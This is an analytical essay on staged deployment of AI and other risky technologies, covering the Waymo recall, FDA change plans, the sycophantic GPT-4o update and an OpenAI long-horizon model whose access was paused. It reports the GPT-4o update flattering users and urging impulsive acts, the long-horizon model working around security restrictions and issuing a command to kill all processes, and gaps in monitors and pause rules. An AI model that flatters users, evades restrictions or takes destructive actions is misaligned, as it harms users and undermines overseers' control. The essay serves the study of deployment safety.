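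The average also didn't reveal a specific problem. In late 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded the violations, and it reported more after Waymo had updated the software. Nobody was hurt, so a count of injury crashes would have included none of these events. A company that measures only injuries during a stage can therefore miss a dangerous behavior and extend it to the whole fleet.

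### A national cap on exempted vehicles

US law limits public exposure to vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards, such as those without a steering wheel, by capping their sales. A maker that gets an exemption may sell at most 2,500 of them in any 12-month period. The cap doesn't apply to Waymo's cars that keep conventional controls.

Congress has considered raising the cap several times. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would have allowed 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 after that. These increases would have followed the calendar regardless of the previous year's results. A House bill introduced in 2026 would raise the cap to 90,000.

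The rule for sizing stages shows how large that step is. Suppose a maker sells 2,500 cars, each drives 50,000 miles in a year, and nobody dies. That is 125 million miles without a death. At the higher cap, 90,000 such cars would drive 4.5 billion miles a year, and the first year's record would rule out only a toll above about 108 deaths over that distance. Human drivers would cause about 45, at one death per 100 million miles. So a year without deaths at the present cap would not show that the larger fleet was as safe as human drivers, although an intermediate step could supply much more evidence.

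A cap of 2,500 vehicles may be too low for a manufacturer to finance a new type of car or learn about rare failures. Both are fair reasons to raise the cap in steps that depend on results.

### Medical changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical software seek authorisation for later changes when they apply to sell a product. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes each planned change, how it will be developed and tested, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided each one passes the tests in the plan.

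The plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as it still detects at least 92% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. The plan might also cover a new brand of scanner. If a retrained version detects only 91% of strokes, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also couldn't use the plan to turn a tool that alerts a doctor into one that decides on treatment, because changes must stay within the product's intended use.

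This is the clearest preset test among the schemes here, and the maker can't choose the pass mark after seeing the result. But the plan covers changes to the software, not how much it is used. A hospital chain could use the program on a hundred times as many patients without triggering any of the plan's tests. An AI developer that copied the idea would have to add levels of use to the list of planned changes, each with its own test.

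### The GPT-4o update that passed its trial

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests and then a trial with a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests generally looked good and the trial seemed to show that people liked the model. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

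The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial capped exposure and the rollback was quick, but the trial measured the wrong outcome. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and which of two answers people preferred. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. Including ten times as many users would probably have made the trial's results more precise without correcting this error.

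The changes had also looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of them together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests each change separately can therefore approve all of them and still release a bad combination.

OpenAI promised to add an optional early testing phase for some updates, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when it can't quantify them and the trial looks good. The second change gives expert testers more influence, which would have helped here, but it also makes the test less definite, because an outsider can't check whether a model "felt" acceptable. A sensible compromise is to let an expert's unresolved doubt delay the next stage, but not to let an expert's approval override a failed test.

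### The pause of a long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI came closer to staged expansion with a model built to work alone for very long periods, giving employees limited, monitored access. The model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed, including working around security restrictions, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company responded to the failures it had observed. OpenAI turned them into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, because forgotten instructions had caused some of the failures. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since checking each step separately won't catch a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to look.

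Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI capped this deployment, observed it closely and was able to stop it. Starting small helped because the problems appeared while only some employees had access. But OpenAI published no threshold for returning the model to use, such as a share of bad actions that the monitor had to catch. Another limitation is that the replays covered failures OpenAI already knew about. The model did not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, so a run without problems may show only that the model acted differently that time.

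Rating severity also required judgement. One action the safeguards missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect. Rating it as minor is defensible if severity means the damage done, but a developer about to expand access should consider what would have happened if the command had worked.

A cap on employee access also doesn't cover testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Tests still expose the outside world to risk if the agents can reach it.

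OpenAI then set a more definite rule for stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring staff to justify continuing is better than waiting for certainty before pausing, but the activity could still run for up to an hour, and the long-horizon model had once needed only about an hour to find a gap in its restrictions.

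OpenAI applied staged expansion to training. While the largest training run was on hold, it used smaller ones to observe the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The company said it wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not say how much.

### Safety cases before training continues

The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training rewards better results. Each one would cover three lines of defence: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring what it does. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

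1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, a high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges within a set time pauses the run automatically.
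5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

The fifth step matters most for an expansion because a developer who has written down the assumptions behind an approval can recognise when one of them stops being true. The automatic pause is stronger than a rule that relies on staff to act, since it works even when no one is monitoring the system. After an investigation into a serious incident ends, OpenAI would publish the findings.

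The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out the guidelines' main gap, which is that they cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A safety case could support a training run without addressing whether a billion people should use the resulting model. OpenAI's separate reviews before internal and external use fill part of that gap.

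In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his objections is that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This seems right for staged expansion, because blocked attempts are much more common than successful ones and so give an earlier and more precise warning that something has changed. However, better monitoring will find more attempts, which can make a safer stage look worse than the last.

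He would also extend the vetoes to the board and technical staff. All the reviewers in the proposal work for the company that wants the run to continue.

OpenAI later proposed shared capability thresholds that would stage the whole industry's progress and could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. The outcome is again hard to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and a company could enter the next stage without anyone else being able to tell.

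### Where stages fail

Staged deployment relies on harms appearing before the next expansion. If use doubles every month and a harm takes six months to become visible, the deployment will be 64 times as large by the time the developer sees it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could develop this slowly, and two days of monitoring, like that after the GPT-4o release, would miss it. To catch such harms, each stage has to last longer than the slowest harm the developer is worried about takes to appear, which is expensive and will often conflict with the release schedule.

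Unreported harm has a similar effect. If people report only one failure in ten, a million uses without a report provide about as much evidence as 100,000 uses without a failure. With a tolerance of 30 failures, the next stage should then have 1 million uses instead of 10 million. The developer has to estimate the reporting rate separately, for example by checking a random sample of tasks. The Cruise case shows why a regulator might want to do that checking itself.

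Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or limit its use. Publication therefore has to meet the standard for all future use at once. The formula for the next stage can't be used to show this, because no finite record supports an unlimited number of uses. The developer can learn from offering the model as a hosted service first, but that stage also tests safeguards that people can remove once they have the weights.

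The formula is least helpful for a failure that would be catastrophic even once. It allows the next stage to include more uses than the developer has already recorded without a failure only if the developer tolerates more than three failures. For a catastrophe, the developer might tolerate a 1 in 100 chance. After a million uses without a failure, the next stage could then include only about 3,300 uses.

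Confidence gained before operation helps, but in the simplified calculation the assessor must begin 99.96% sure that the system has no such fault to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 during a stage as large as the whole clean record. Nearly all the assurance therefore has to come from outside the stages: containment that makes the catastrophe impossible, separate safeguards that the developer has tested against it, or a decision not to give the system that ability. OpenAI's restriction of Astra's most dangerous cyber functions to a small group is an example of the last, and a long period without an attack would be weak evidence for lifting it.
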